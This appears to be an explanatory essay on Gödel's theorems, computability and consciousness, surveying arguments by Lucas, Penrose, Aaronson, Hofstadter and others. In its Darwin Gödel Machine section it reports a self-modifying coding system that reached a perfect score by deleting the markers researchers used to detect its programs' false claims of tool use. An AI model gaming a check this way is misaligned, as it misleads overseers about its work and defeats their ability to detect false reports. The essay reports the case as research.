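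Kampis also describes a paradox that can arise with two voting chambers, A and B. Suppose B decides by a majority of 5 to 4, and A passes a rule that B must from now on have a majority of 6 to 3. B has to approve the new rule, but rejects it by 5 votes to 4. The rejection is valid under the old rule, but B's majority is too small under the new one. A program that played Nomic would need a way to determine which rule applies.

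One of Suber's initial rules requires a unanimous vote to change a rule, but it switches automatically to a simple majority if nobody has amended it after two full rounds of turns. Almost every other change in Nomic comes from the players, and Kampis asks whether the rules could produce all their own changes instead. They could, by the argument about R, if a program computed each player's proposals and votes from the current rules and the history of the game. If people make those decisions, whether the whole game is algorithmic depends on whether people are, so Nomic cannot be used to settle that question.

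Kampis nevertheless believes that complete self-modification occurs in nature, and that it is not algorithmic. His examples are "component-systems", which produce their own components, as the molecules in a cell do. He argues that every algorithm has a fixed "reading frame", or way of connecting the symbols on a machine's tape with the machine's operations, whereas molecules can change how other molecules are read.

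In some viruses, one stretch of DNA codes for more than one protein. Cells read DNA in groups of three letters, so the protein depends on where they start. The sequence ATGGCATGA divides into ATG, GCA and TGA when read from its first letter, and these code for the amino acids methionine and alanine and a signal to stop. If the cell starts at the second letter instead, the first two groups are TGG and CAT, which code for tryptophan and histidine.

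A program can also start reading a string at different places. It can do this without listing them, because the instruction "start at letter n" covers infinitely many reading frames. Kampis expects the reply that a Turing machine could have many reading frames, and answers that it could have only a bounded set, whereas a component-system always allows one more. To show that component-systems are not algorithmic, he would need to show that no rule generates their reading frames, but he only asks the reader to agree that these frames are "never finitely definable".

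Brains also have a lowest level that does not change. Hofstadter places it at the neurons. Learning changes the connections between them but not the laws of physics they obey. If an unchanging lowest level made a mind impossible, people would not have minds either.

A defender of the argument can reply that a computer's lowest level is computable, while the brain's may not be. Savelyev (2018), in *Non-Computability of Human Intelligence*, points out that deterministic laws need not be computable. For example, a lamp could flash in the nth second if and only if the nth computer program eventually stops. This law determines every flash, but no algorithm can predict them all.

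Kampis's fixed level therefore distinguishes computers from minds only if the laws governing brains are uncomputable in some way that affects thought. The fact that people change their rules does not support this claim about physics.

### Answers that a program can take back

Changing rules does give a program one ability that it would otherwise lack, provided it may also take back earlier answers. No algorithm can give a correct final answer to every question about whether a program stops. But the following procedure eventually has the right answer to each one:

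1. Answer "never stops".
2. Run the program.
3. If it stops, change the answer to "stops".

| Program | Answer after 10 steps | Answer after 100 steps | Answer after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at step 7 | stops | stops | stops |
| Stops at step 500 | never stops | never stops | stops |
| Never stops | never stops | never stops | never stops |

The procedure changes its answer at most once, and it computes the right answer "in the limit". But when its answer is "never stops", it doesn't indicate whether that answer is final. After 100 steps, it gives the same answer for the second program as for the third. If it could always indicate when its answer was final, it would solve the halting problem in the ordinary sense, which Turing proved impossible.

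In 1959 the American logician Joseph Shoenfield showed that a procedure allowed to change each answer finitely many times can settle exactly the questions that a machine with an oracle for the halting problem can settle.

Computation in the limit cannot settle in general whether a program stops on every input. A natural attempt tests the inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on, answering "yes" for a moment whenever the program stops on the next one and "no" while waiting. If the program stops on every input, this procedure keeps changing its answer forever. No other procedure works for all programs either. Computation in the limit also cannot produce Turing's uncomputable sequence of 1936.

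A diagonal argument shows why such limits exist. We can number all the procedures that print "yes" or "no" and may change their answers. Suppose that one of them, Q, given any number n, eventually settles on the correct answer to whether procedure n settles on "yes" when given n. Let D be the procedure that, given n, runs Q on n and always prints the opposite of Q's current answer, and let d be D's number. If Q settles on "yes" for d, then D settles on "no" when given d. If Q settles on "no", D settles on "yes". Q is wrong in both cases, so it can't exist.

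Retraction also lets a program avoid the limit set by the usual form of Gödel's first theorem. Suppose a program goes through all the sentences of arithmetic in order. It adds each sentence to Peano arithmetic (PA) if the result is consistent with its earlier choices, and otherwise adds the sentence's negation. Checking consistency is a halting problem, because a search for a contradiction stops if and only if there is one. The program can therefore assume consistency until it finds a contradiction, then reverse the choice responsible and reconsider the later ones. Each choice changes only finitely often. If PA is consistent, the final choices form a complete and consistent theory.

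Gödel's theorem does not apply to this theory, because no machine can list its sentences without sometimes having to withdraw one. But the theory must contain falsehoods. A formula of arithmetic can define which sentences the program finally accepts. If these were exactly the true sentences, the formula would define arithmetical truth, which Tarski proved impossible.

Savelyev (2020), in *Incompleteness for Stably Consistent Formal Systems*, extends Gödel's theorems to machines that retract statements. At each moment such a machine may assert a sentence or withdraw it. A sentence is stable if the machine asserts it at some moment and never withdraws it afterwards. Savelyev assumes that the stable sentences include the axioms of Robinson arithmetic, and adds two conditions:

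- **Stable 1-consistency.** The stable sentences are consistent, and they never prove "some number has property P" while also disproving P for each particular number, where P is a property that Robinson arithmetic can decide.
- **Stable 2-consistency.** The same holds for more complicated properties of the form "the number m stands in relation R to every number", where Robinson arithmetic can decide the relation R.

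One can then use the machine's program to construct a sentence that the stable sentences do not prove if the first condition holds and do not disprove if the second holds. If the stable sentences include the axioms of PA and satisfy the first condition, they do not prove that this condition holds. The complete theory described above is consistent but fails at least one of the two stronger conditions, so it does not contradict this result.

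Savelyev's theorem also covers the program that provisionally accepts general statements about numbers and drops those that fail a test, provided it also permanently asserts the axioms of PA. The program keeps every true statement of the form "every number has property P", but at least one more complicated truth remains unproved.

Savelyev applies the theorem to humanity, counting the majority view as what humanity asserts. Suppose the sentences people permanently accept include the theorems of Robinson arithmetic and satisfy the first condition. Then either some meaningful processes in the brain are uncomputable, or there is a true sentence of arithmetic that humanity will never permanently decide. This is a version of Gödel's disjunction for reasoners who make mistakes and correct them. It does not show which alternative is true.

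Savelyev finds it inconceivable that humanity fails the first condition, because human knowledge appears to converge on the truth. The correction of Kempe's proof about map colouring is consistent with this convergence. But the condition also covers mistakes that nobody will ever correct, and we can observe only the ones that people have corrected.

Savelyev also notes that an ordinary machine can decide the halting problem if we count only the answers it eventually settles on, so idealising a computable reasoner can make it appear uncomputable. Suppose an immortal mathematician eventually reached the right belief about every halting question. Her final beliefs would be uncomputable, but she might still be a machine that sometimes revises its answers.

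### Outside input and chance

R computes each change from the machine's present code and data, but real machines and people also learn from their surroundings. To reproduce a machine that receives input, R needs the same input at the same points. If a computable process produces the input, a larger fixed program can simulate both the machine and its surroundings. If not, the machine may be able to do things that no program without input can. For example, a simple program could copy out the answers to all halting questions if its environment supplied them.

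In that case the surroundings would be uncomputable, but the program would still be an algorithm. Copying the same answers would not show that a person's mind was uncomputable. Outside input makes learning possible, as Yee says, but this is true for both people and machines.

Randomness is different because a machine can use it to generate new data that contain no information about the world. Suppose a machine tosses a fair coin forever and prints the results. There are only countably many computable sequences, and each has probability zero, so the machine will almost certainly print a sequence that no ordinary program can print.

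But random choices do not help a machine list a particular uncomputable set. In 1956 Karel de Leeuw, Edward Moore, Claude Shannon and Norman Shapiro proved that an ordinary machine can list any set that a machine tossing a fair coin has a nonzero chance of listing exactly.

If the original machine's chance of success is more than a half, the ordinary machine simulates all possible series of tosses and prints an item as soon as series with a total probability of more than a half have led to it. This prints every member of the set and no non-members, because a non-member appears only when the original machine fails, which has a probability of less than a half. If the original chance of success is smaller, some finite series of initial tosses raises it above a half, and the programmer can write that series into the ordinary machine.

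A coin-tossing machine has zero probability of listing exactly the truths of arithmetic. Carl Jockusch and Robert Soare showed in 1972 that it also has zero probability of producing any complete and consistent extension of PA. A program that may retract its choices can produce such an extension in the limit. If the brain contains random events that behave like tosses of a fair coin, these theorems limit it in the same way.

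Randomness can make a search more convenient without making an uncomputable problem computable. Turing recommends including a random element in a learning machine, and gives the example of looking for a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits (the answer is 81). One can test the numbers in order, or pick them at random until one works. The random method doesn't require a record of which numbers one has tried, but it may test the same number twice.

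### The Gödel machine and a working successor

In *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel*, the German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2009) describes a design for a program that could rewrite all of its own software. His Gödel machine starts with an ordinary program that deals with its environment and a second program that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its initial software, its environment and a measure of success, such as its expected total reward over the rest of its lifetime.

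The proof searcher systematically produces pairs, each consisting of a program for rewriting the software and an attempted proof. It looks for a proof that making the rewrite immediately would lead to greater expected success than leaving the software as it is. When it finds one, the machine makes the change, which may replace the proof searcher itself. If the machine leaves the software as it is, it keeps looking for better rewrites, so the proof must also show that making this rewrite now is better than waiting for another.

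In Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, the rule by which the hardware moves from one state to the next stays fixed. The machine can replace its original axioms only if it first proves from them that the replacement would be useful. Schmidhuber accepts that Gödel's theorem therefore limits the machine. It has to ignore every improvement it cannot prove useful, and one can construct environments in which it never proves any change useful. He answers that people could not do much without a proof either. However, people often adopt a new method because it has worked in a few trials.

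The second incompleteness theorem causes a more specific difficulty. Suppose the machine considers a new version of itself that would also act only on proofs from the same axioms. The natural justification for this version is that whatever the axioms prove is true, but if the axioms are consistent, they cannot prove this about themselves. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff analysed this problem for self-modifying agents in 2013. The machine may still be able to prove that a particular change is useful, for example by proving that a new program gives the same answers in less time.

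In 2025 Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues built the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that tests changes to its own code instead of proving them useful. It began with a short program that used a language model to write software. In each round, the system picked a program from its archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The chosen program edited a copy of its own code, and the system tested the new version on programming tasks. The system added new versions to the archive if they could still edit code.

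After 80 rounds, the best program solved 50.0% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real faults in software projects, compared with 20.0% for the original. On a second set of tasks in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The system's changes to itself included better tools for viewing and editing files and a method for making several attempts and choosing the best. Zhang and her colleagues also ran a version in which the original program did all the editing. This version improved less, which suggests that the programs had become better at improving programs.

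| | Gödel machine | Darwin Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|
| What can change | all the software, including the proof searcher | the code that directs the language model |
| What stays fixed | how the hardware moves between states | the language model, the method of choosing programs, the test tasks |
| Reason for making or keeping a change | a proof that it increases expected success | the new version can still edit code |
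| What its designers measured | nothing, as it is a theoretical design | the share of programming tasks solved |

Even on the fixed tests, a higher score did not always mean a better program. In a separate experiment, Zhang and her colleagues asked the system to stop its programs from falsely reporting that they had used a tool. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers the researchers used to detect false reports.

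The Darwin Gödel Machine shows that a program can usefully revise the procedure it uses to revise itself. This counts against the claim that only people can step back from their own methods. Zhang and her colleagues measured only programming ability, so the result is not evidence that the system can do everything people can.

### Feferman's open schemas

Feferman suggested in 2009 that mathematical thought follows a fixed, finite set of principles without being the output of any one formal system. The principles he had in mind are schemas, which contain a blank that one can fill with any suitable property. The schema of mathematical induction is an example:

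*If 0 has property P, and n + 1 has P whenever n has it, then every number has P.*

In Peano arithmetic (PA), the induction schema covers only properties that the language of arithmetic can express. Feferman proposed that mathematicians accept induction for any property they come to regard as definite, even one that involves a concept nobody has thought of yet. The schema stays the same, but more conclusions follow from it as people acquire new concepts.

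Truth is one such concept. Suppose that we add the word "true" to PA, with Tarski's rules for sentences of arithmetic, such as the rule that "A and B" is true if and only if A is true and B is true. If we apply induction only to the old properties, we cannot prove any new sentence of arithmetic. But if we also apply induction to properties that involve truth, we can prove Con(PA):

1. The axioms of PA are true.
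2. If all the earlier lines of a proof are true, the next line is true.
3. By induction on the number of lines, every theorem of PA is true.
4. "0 = 1" is not true, so PA does not prove it.

The consistency of PA therefore follows from the familiar induction schema and a new concept, without a separate axiom stating that PA is consistent. People who reason this way go beyond PA while still following the same schema.

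Computers can follow open schemas too. In the proof-checking program Lean, for example, the induction rule applies unchanged to any property a user defines later, including one based on a new concept that the user introduces with additional axioms. The user still has to supply the concept, and Feferman's proposal does not cover where people get theirs.

If an algorithm supplied all the new concepts and their rules, a machine could list everything that followed from them. The algorithm might, for example, add a concept of truth for arithmetic, then one for the enlarged language, and so on. If the resulting theory was consistent, it would have a Gödel sentence like any other formal system. If no algorithm could supply all the concepts that people will form, human mathematics might never fit into a single formal system, even though its schemas stayed the same. Feferman's schemas are compatible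 with both possibilities, so they leave open Copeland's question of whether people produce new methods in a computable sequence.

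## From mathematical insight to conscious experience

So far the dispute has been about what people can prove. Consciousness also includes experiences such as toothache, which do not require proving anything. Even if people could recognise truths that no machine can prove, showing that no machine can feel pain would require a further premise.

*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* classifies fourteen objections to digital consciousness by level and by degree of force. Level 1 objections concern which outputs a system gives for which inputs, level 2 objections its algorithm, and level 3 objections its physical structure. An objection of degree 1 denies that computation determines consciousness but does not directly rule out conscious computers. One of degree 2 makes conscious computers seem unlikely, and one of degree 3 makes them impossible. The Gödelian objection is at level 1 and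 has degree 3. Like any level 1 objection, it needs the premise that consciousness requires some problem-solving ability that digital systems lack.

Consciousness does not seem to require the ability to recognise Gödel sentences, because newborn babies and adults who have never learned any logic feel pain. A defender might instead claim that the ability requires consciousness, but it would not follow that machines without the ability are unconscious, because conscious beings such as babies can also lack it.

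Garrido-Merchán (2024), in *Machine Consciousness as Pseudoscience*, moves from mathematical proof to conscious experience without any such premise. He argues that mathematicians' ability to understand and accept Gödel's theorems suggests they can transcend any algorithm. But his main reason for calling consciousness uncomputable is that awareness only observes states and is not itself an algorithm, which a computationalist would deny. He also calls the study of machine consciousness a pseudoscience because nobody can measure consciousness from outside, but his own claim that machines lack consciousness is untestable for the same reason.

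Lucas, Penrose, Hoel, and the philosophers Jonathan Shear and Neil Sims each propose a more specific link.

### Lucas on self-reflection

Lucas connects Gödel's theorem with consciousness through self-reference. A machine's Gödel sentence is about what that machine can prove, so he compares asking the machine about it to asking the machine to be self-conscious. He says that conscious beings who know something also know that they know it, know that they know that, and so on for as long as anyone keeps asking. He denies that this requires an endless series of selves, each observing the last. He argues that a conscious being is a unity and can criticise its own performance without an extra part, whereas a machine can take its own performance into account only by becoming a different machine, "the old machine with a 'new part' added".

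Endless knowledge about one's own knowledge does not distinguish people from machines. Whenever the machine in Carlson's theorem knows something, it also knows that it knows it. An ordinary program can answer questions about such knowledge with a single rule. If asked whether it knows that it knows that 7 is prime, it removes one "knows that" at a time until it only has to look up whether 7 is prime. The same rule works for a thousand repetitions, so the program does not need a separate part for each one.

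A program can also criticise its own performance without any new instructions. For example, it could multiply by a quick method, check some of the answers by a slow method and count the errors. If the quick method often fails for numbers above a million, the program switches to the slow method for those. This changes only the contents of its memory. Lucas could say that a machine with a different memory is a different machine, but people also remember what they learn by criticising themselves, and he considers them the same people afterwards.

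Self-reflection does not reveal whether one's reasoning is consistent, which Lucas needs to know to recognise a Gödel sentence as true. Frege was conscious and thought hard about his own axioms, but he learned of the contradiction in them through a letter from Russell.

Lucas admits that his thesis now becomes "more a matter of conceptual analysis than mathematical discovery". He considers Turing's suggestion that a machine might start to have ideas of its own above some critical complexity, much as little happens in a nuclear pile until it reaches a critical size. Lucas accepts that people might one day create a mind out of valves and relays. But he says it would no longer be a machine "within the meaning of the act", because nobody could understand the whole in terms of the operations of its parts.

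Lucas does not claim that an artefact could never be conscious, so his position is weaker in this respect than the degree 3 objection that the 2025 classification attributes to him and Penrose. But if the artefact's valves and relays all kept following their ordinary rules, a program could calculate what they would do, however many there were, and computationalists would still count the artefact as a machine. To escape this conclusion, Lucas needs complicated arrangements of valves to break rules that simple ones obey. He gives no reason to expect this, and calling the artefact a mind does not provide one.

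### Penrose on understanding and awareness

In *Shadows of the Mind*, Penrose argues that mathematicians recognise truths by understanding them, not by following an algorithm, and that understanding requires awareness. He concludes that awareness involves something that no computation can reproduce. He also believes that no computer could perfectly imitate a conscious person, whereas some other critics of computationalism believe that a computer could do so without experiencing anything.

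Penrose's term "understanding" could mean the ability to recognise mathematical truths, or the experience of suddenly seeing why something must be true. If he means the ability, he has to explain why it requires awareness. If he means the experience, he has to explain why it makes people reliable, since Frege presumably had it when he thought about Basic Law V, which Russell showed leads to a contradiction.

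Suppose mathematical understanding requires awareness, and no algorithm can reproduce that understanding. Awareness might still be computable, because the uncomputable part of understanding could be something else. Similarly, a cake requires flour and is sweet, but the flour isn't what makes it sweet. Penrose therefore needs a separate reason to conclude that awareness is the uncomputable part.

Penrose looks for this ingredient in physics. In quantum mechanics, a particle can be in a superposition, a combination of states such as being in two places at once, but a measurement finds it in only one. Penrose thinks that gravity makes superpositions collapse into a single state, that the outcome is not computable, and that such collapses contribute to consciousness. He and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff have proposed that the relevant collapses happen in microtubules, tiny protein tubes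 inside neurons. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* lists this proposal separately from the Gödelian objection, at level 3, because it concerns the brain's physical structure. Its degree is 1 if quantum computers count as digital, and probably 3 if they don't.

In *Can computers become conscious?*, his reply to Penrose at a 2016 symposium, Aaronson praises Penrose for accepting the burden, which most sceptics about artificial intelligence avoid, of naming a physical property that would make brains different from every existing computer. He also credits Penrose with recognising that known physics does not provide one. But Aaronson sees no compelling evidence that any physical process solves uncomputable problems. He would keep quantum mechanics unchanged until an experiment detects a deviation, and he is unwilling to oppose neuroscientists' consensus about what matters in the brain.

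His most important objection would apply even if Penrose were right about the physics. An oracle for the halting problem, he says, seems just as "robotic" and "unconscious" as a Turing machine. The lamp that flashes in the nth second if and only if the nth program stops behaves uncomputably, but this is no reason to think that it has experiences. Uncomputable powers would explain what the brain can calculate but leave open why the calculation feels like anything.

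Aaronson also denies that he can simply see which formal systems are consistent. He is very confident that Peano arithmetic (PA) is consistent, and the standard axioms of set theory seem consistent to him too. But he has no idea whether they remain consistent when one adds an axiom asserting that certain extremely large infinite sets, called rank-into-rank cardinals, exist. He judges consistency by trial and error, and Gödel's theorem does not prevent a program from using the same fallible process.

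A defender could answer that the program would only report that PA is consistent, whereas a person really sees it. Aaronson replies that the defender then has no reason to talk about PA, and could just as well talk about the taste of a fresh strawberry, which no outside description seems to capture. This is a good reply, because if the difference between the person and the program is how it feels to see a truth, incompleteness plays no part in the argument.

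According to Aaronson, Penrose suggested at the symposium that one could argue from evolution instead of Gödel's theorem. The argument is that an algorithm specifically for producing mathematical truths would not have helped our ancestors escape sabre-toothed tigers, so evolution must have given people a general capacity for understanding, which they later applied to mathematics. This is plausible, but the capacity could still be algorithmic. Penrose claimed that understanding is inherently non-algorithmic, which is what Gödel's theorem was supposed to show.

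Aaronson nevertheless finds consciousness mysterious. He asks whether an enormous table listing a person's responses in every possible five-minute conversation would be conscious, and whether anyone would have to consult it first. He suggests that the important difference between brains and programs may be that people can copy programs exactly, whereas quantum mechanics might prevent anyone from copying a brain in enough detail. This suggestion does not depend on incompleteness or on the brain solving uncomputable problems.

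### The observer outside the system

Shear and Sims (2018), in *Going Outside the System*, agree that Penrose's argument fails. They say that a purely mathematical argument cannot establish an empirical fact about human minds. Gödel hoped to prove that the mind is more than a finite mechanism, but he expected to need philosophical and psychological grounds as well as mathematical ones. In a draft letter, he conjectured that it might help to investigate reasoning through phenomenology, the study of experience from the first-person point of view.

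Phenomenologists generally hold that every ordinary experience has a subject and an object, which Shear and Sims call the "I-it" structure. To isolate this structure, they use reports from several traditions of meditation, which describe a state in which all sights, thoughts and feelings have faded, leaving only a bare awareness surrounded by empty space. Readers can get some idea of this state by imagining themselves floating in space, with no sense of their bodies, while the stars go out one by one. Shear and Sims conclude that a person's point of view is never among the objects that the person experiences.

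Shear and Sims use this to explain how a mathematician steps outside a formal system. Franzén had warned that the image of going outside the system is too seductive, because we know of no general method for proving things about a system that the system cannot prove. Shear and Sims answer that the mind doesn't need to step outside, because it is already outside everything it thinks about. Only its attention moves, from the system to something else, as it might to the sound of a dog barking. Rickles uses a similar picture of the observer to conclude almost the opposite, that there is one standpoint people can never leave.

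Shear and Sims argue that, since attention can leave any algorithmic system, human mathematical thought cannot be entirely algorithmic. But an algorithm can have a similar ability. A computer's operating system is an algorithm, and it can interrupt any program it runs and start another, whatever the first program was doing. It can even interrupt a second copy of itself that is running as an ordinary program. Likewise, the process directing people's attention may still be algorithmic even if they can turn their attention away from any system they are considering.

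Shear and Sims concede something similar in a footnote. They say their conclusion about how thoughts appear in experience implies nothing about whether the brain states that cause those thoughts are algorithmic. They compare this to a cartoon, in which characters can defy gravity although the computer that displays them obeys it. Similarly, an algorithm might cause thoughts that no algorithm seems able to capture.

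They also offer a second argument, which is meant to work without phenomenology:

1. Gödel's proof includes a step outside the system, and this step must apply to every system that the theorem covers.
2. Suppose that an algorithmic system P can prove the theorem by Gödel's method. P must be able to express arithmetic, so the theorem covers P.
3. P must therefore be able to step outside itself.
4. This would require P to reason with its own Gödel sentence and with the concept of truth, which have no coherent meaning in P.
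5. So no algorithmic system can prove the theorem by Gödel's method, although Gödel did.

Step 4 is mistaken. P's Gödel sentence is an ordinary but very long sentence of arithmetic, which P can express and draw conclusions from. P cannot define truth for all its own sentences, but the theorem can be proved without the concept of truth. Shear and Sims quote the informal introduction to Gödel's 1931 paper as evidence that he relied on a step outside the system. But in the exact proof that follows, he replaces the assumption that the system proves only truths with a weaker, purely formal one.

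So P only has to prove that if P is consistent, then P does not prove its Gödel sentence. P can prove this about itself as easily as about any other system, because the conditional does not assert that P is consistent. As Davis explained, PA proves this conditional about itself.

### Computer-checked proofs

Computers have also checked complete proofs of the incompleteness theorems. The three best-known projects used different programs:

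| Author | Year | Program | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natarajan Shankar | 1986 | Boyer–Moore theorem prover | the first theorem, for a theory of finite sets |
| Russell O'Connor | 2005 | Coq | the first theorem, for a weak system of arithmetic and its suitable extensions |
| Lawrence Paulson | 2013 | Isabelle | both theorems, for a theory of finite sets |

In each project, a person chose the theorem, wrote the definitions and divided the proof into lemmas. Paulson, for example, closely followed a detailed proof that Stanisław Świerczkowski had published in 2003. The programs filled in many of the smaller steps and checked every inference. None of them discovered Gödel's theorem, but each verified that its own fixed axioms and rules were enough for the proof.

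O'Connor's proof also contains a clear case of a machine reasoning about a system from outside. Coq's rules are stronger than those of Peano arithmetic, so he could prove in Coq that Peano arithmetic is consistent and therefore incomplete. If Coq is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency in the same way, but nobody has shown that people can do this for their own reasoning either.

People had arguably taken the important step before the computer started, but in 2005 Sieg and Clinton Field described a program that searched for proofs of both theorems by itself. They gave it the self-referential sentence, the basic facts about provability, and search rules that covered, among other things, when to move between statements in the formal system and statements about it. Sieg and Field had supplied the hardest ideas, but the program made the move that Shear and Sims consider non-algorithmic.

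There is no evidence that Isabelle experiences anything when it checks a proof. If the proof required the relation between subject and object that people find in experience, Isabelle would need that relation too. Shear and Sims could reply that only Paulson proved the theorem, because only he understood it. But "proving" would then mean more than producing a valid proof, and it would require understanding by definition.

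### Consciousness as a Gödel sentence

In *Consciousness as a Gödel sentence in the language of science*, Hoel asks why science has made so little progress in explaining experience. He suggests that a complete theory might be out of reach, comparing science to a formal system and a theory of consciousness to its Gödel sentence. The suggestion concerns the limits of science rather than what minds can prove. He admits that he has no direct evidence, and that it is only conceivable that science is a formal system.

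Making the suggestion exact would require specifying the axioms of science and what counts as a proof. The axioms could be the laws of physics and a list of observations, with ordinary deduction as proof. If a machine can recognise the axioms and they include enough arithmetic, this system has a Gödel sentence. But that sentence is about numbers, and nothing connects it with experience.

Hoel also suggests that science might be an abstract machine for rejecting hypotheses. Gödel's construction can be adapted to such a machine. Suppose that it rejects only false hypotheses, and consider the hypothesis "The machine will reject this hypothesis." If the machine rejected it, the hypothesis would be true, so the machine would have rejected a truth. The machine therefore never rejects it, which makes the hypothesis false. So at least one false hypothesis always survives, but it concerns the machine's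 own behaviour and has nothing to do with consciousness.

Real scientists also reject hypotheses that turn out to be true, and later change their minds. A machine that does this may withdraw its answers, so the usual form of Gödel's theorem doesn't apply to it.

Hoel's circumstantial evidence includes an image from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. A complete map of the universe might still have no "you are here" sign to relate it to its reader. Hoel thinks consciousness is missing from science in a similar way. But a perfect map of a city also leaves out the position of a delivery robot using it, whether or not the robot is conscious, so this kind of omission is not specific to experience.

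Hoel also discusses Chalmers's argument about zombies, which are imaginary beings physically identical to people but without experience. Chalmers argues that if a world of zombies is conceivable, physical facts do not determine consciousness, so materialism is false. Hoel imagines a zombie version of Descartes, called Zescartes, who gives the same argument. In the zombie world materialism is true, so Zescartes reaches a false conclusion. Hoel infers that the argument requires the premise that the speaker is conscious. But no behaviour, experiment or introspection distinguishes Zescartes from Descartes, so neither of them can establish this premise, a limitation Hoel calls incompleteness.

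If the zombie argument is right, some evidence does not settle who is conscious. That alone does not make the question like a Gödel sentence, because evidence can leave ordinary questions open too. For example, looking at the outside of two sealed envelopes may not show which one contains a winning ticket. We can prove that a Gödel sentence is true if its system is consistent, but nobody has a similar proof that consciousness exists if science is consistent.

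Galileo excluded qualities such as colours and tastes, as people experience them, from the subject matter of science. Hoel also compares this with the attempt by Russell and the British mathematician Alfred North Whitehead to keep self-reference out of mathematics. But if Galileo's decision explains the difficulty, the language of science lacks the concepts needed to describe experience, whereas a system's language can express its Gödel sentence even though the system cannot prove it. Galileo's science is more like addition-only arithmetic, which leaves out multiplication but can prove or disprove every statement in its language.

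### Limits on self-knowledge

Hoel and Lucas both start from something that people find hard to explain about themselves, but a purely computational process could have the same difficulty. For example, a robot's camera might convert light into voltages. One part of the robot's program turns the voltages into labels such as "red" or "green", and the part that answers questions receives only these labels. If someone asks how it recognises red, the robot can report only that the object looks red.

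Engineers could give the robot a manual describing all its wiring. It could then explain how the camera works, but the label "red" would still arrive without any trace of the calculation behind it. The robot might well report that red seems to be something more than wiring. This shows that a process can be computational even if it has no complete account of how it works. It does not show that the robot has experiences, or that human experience is nothing more than this kind of processing.

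Hofstadter thinks that people are in a similar position. They are aware of their thoughts but not of the neurons that produce them, and he says that the neural level is "shielded from our view". As a result, the self seems to be something independent that directs the brain. Hofstadter uses Gödel's proof to explain how a machine could have a self, while Lucas and Penrose use Gödel's theorem to argue that a self cannot be a machine.

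### Hofstadter's strange loop

In a strange loop, someone moves through a series of levels, apparently always upwards, and ends up where they started. Nenu explains how Hofstadter applies this idea to Gödel's proof and to the brain. In Gödel's proof, sentences about numbers turn out to represent facts about the system itself. Similarly, the brain's symbols for things in the world come to represent the brain's own activity. Hofstadter identifies consciousness with the self-symbol.

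Babies have only the beginnings of a self-symbol. They move things and see the results. Later, they learn from other people's reactions that they are, for example, funny or bad at public speaking. Each reaction changes the self-symbol, which affects what they do next.

Hofstadter also uses Gödel's proof to argue that the self has a kind of causal power. Trying out combinations of axioms and rules would never reveal why a Gödel sentence has no proof. The reason becomes clear only when one considers what the sentence means. He also gives the physical example of a chain of dominoes arranged to test whether 641 is prime. One could explain why a particular domino never falls by describing every collision between the others, but it is more helpful to say that 641 is prime. He thinks "because I wanted to" can likewise be the best explanation of an action, even though the neurons follow physical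 laws throughout.

Nenu accepts that higher-level explanations can be useful, but doubts that Gödel's theorem is needed to show this. He imagines a chess position in which White has a bishop on g5, although the pawns enclosing its starting square, c1, have never moved. White still has all eight pawns, so the bishop cannot be a promoted pawn, and no sequence of legal moves leads to this position. One could search for such a sequence indefinitely, but a short argument about the position as a whole shows that none exists, without using self-reference.

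Nenu also objects that Hofstadter's comparison uses "cause" in two senses. The meaning of a Gödel sentence may be the reason it has no proof, but nothing happens in a formal system, so the sentence causes no events. A self that influences the brain would have to affect events. Hofstadter replies in effect that causes and abstract reasons are hard to separate when explaining large patterns. The domino example supports him on this point, but the primality of 641 adds no force to those the dominoes already exert on one another.

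Nenu's most technical criticism is of Hofstadter's claim that one can infer whether a sentence is provable merely from what it says about itself. If so, a sentence that says "I am provable" should be provable. But whether it is depends on how one expresses provability. One could use the formula "x is the code number of a provable sentence other than 0 = 1". If the system is consistent, this formula applies to exactly the provable sentences. Because the formula excludes "0 = 1" by definition, the system can prove that "0 = 1" holds if and only if the formula applies to it. In this sense "0 = 1" says that it is provable, although the system refutes it.

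According to results Nenu cites from the logicians Albert Visser and Lavinia Picollo, such a sentence can be provable, refutable or neither, depending on the formula. Hofstadter could require a formula that meets certain standard conditions, which guarantee that the sentence is provable. But Nenu points out that people can check these conditions only if they know how the formula was constructed. Nobody knows how neurons construct a self-symbol, or what the corresponding conditions for a brain would be.

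Even if Hofstadter's comparison worked, it would explain how a system represents itself, which a system might do without experiencing anything. Chalmers, Hofstadter's former doctoral student, says the analysis is more about introspection and free will than about experience. Hoel remarks that even a video game character might have a rudimentary form of the self-reference Hofstadter describes, and nobody thinks the character feels pain. Hofstadter usually answers that the problem of experience will disappear for anyone who really understands his account. Nenu expects this answer to convince few people.
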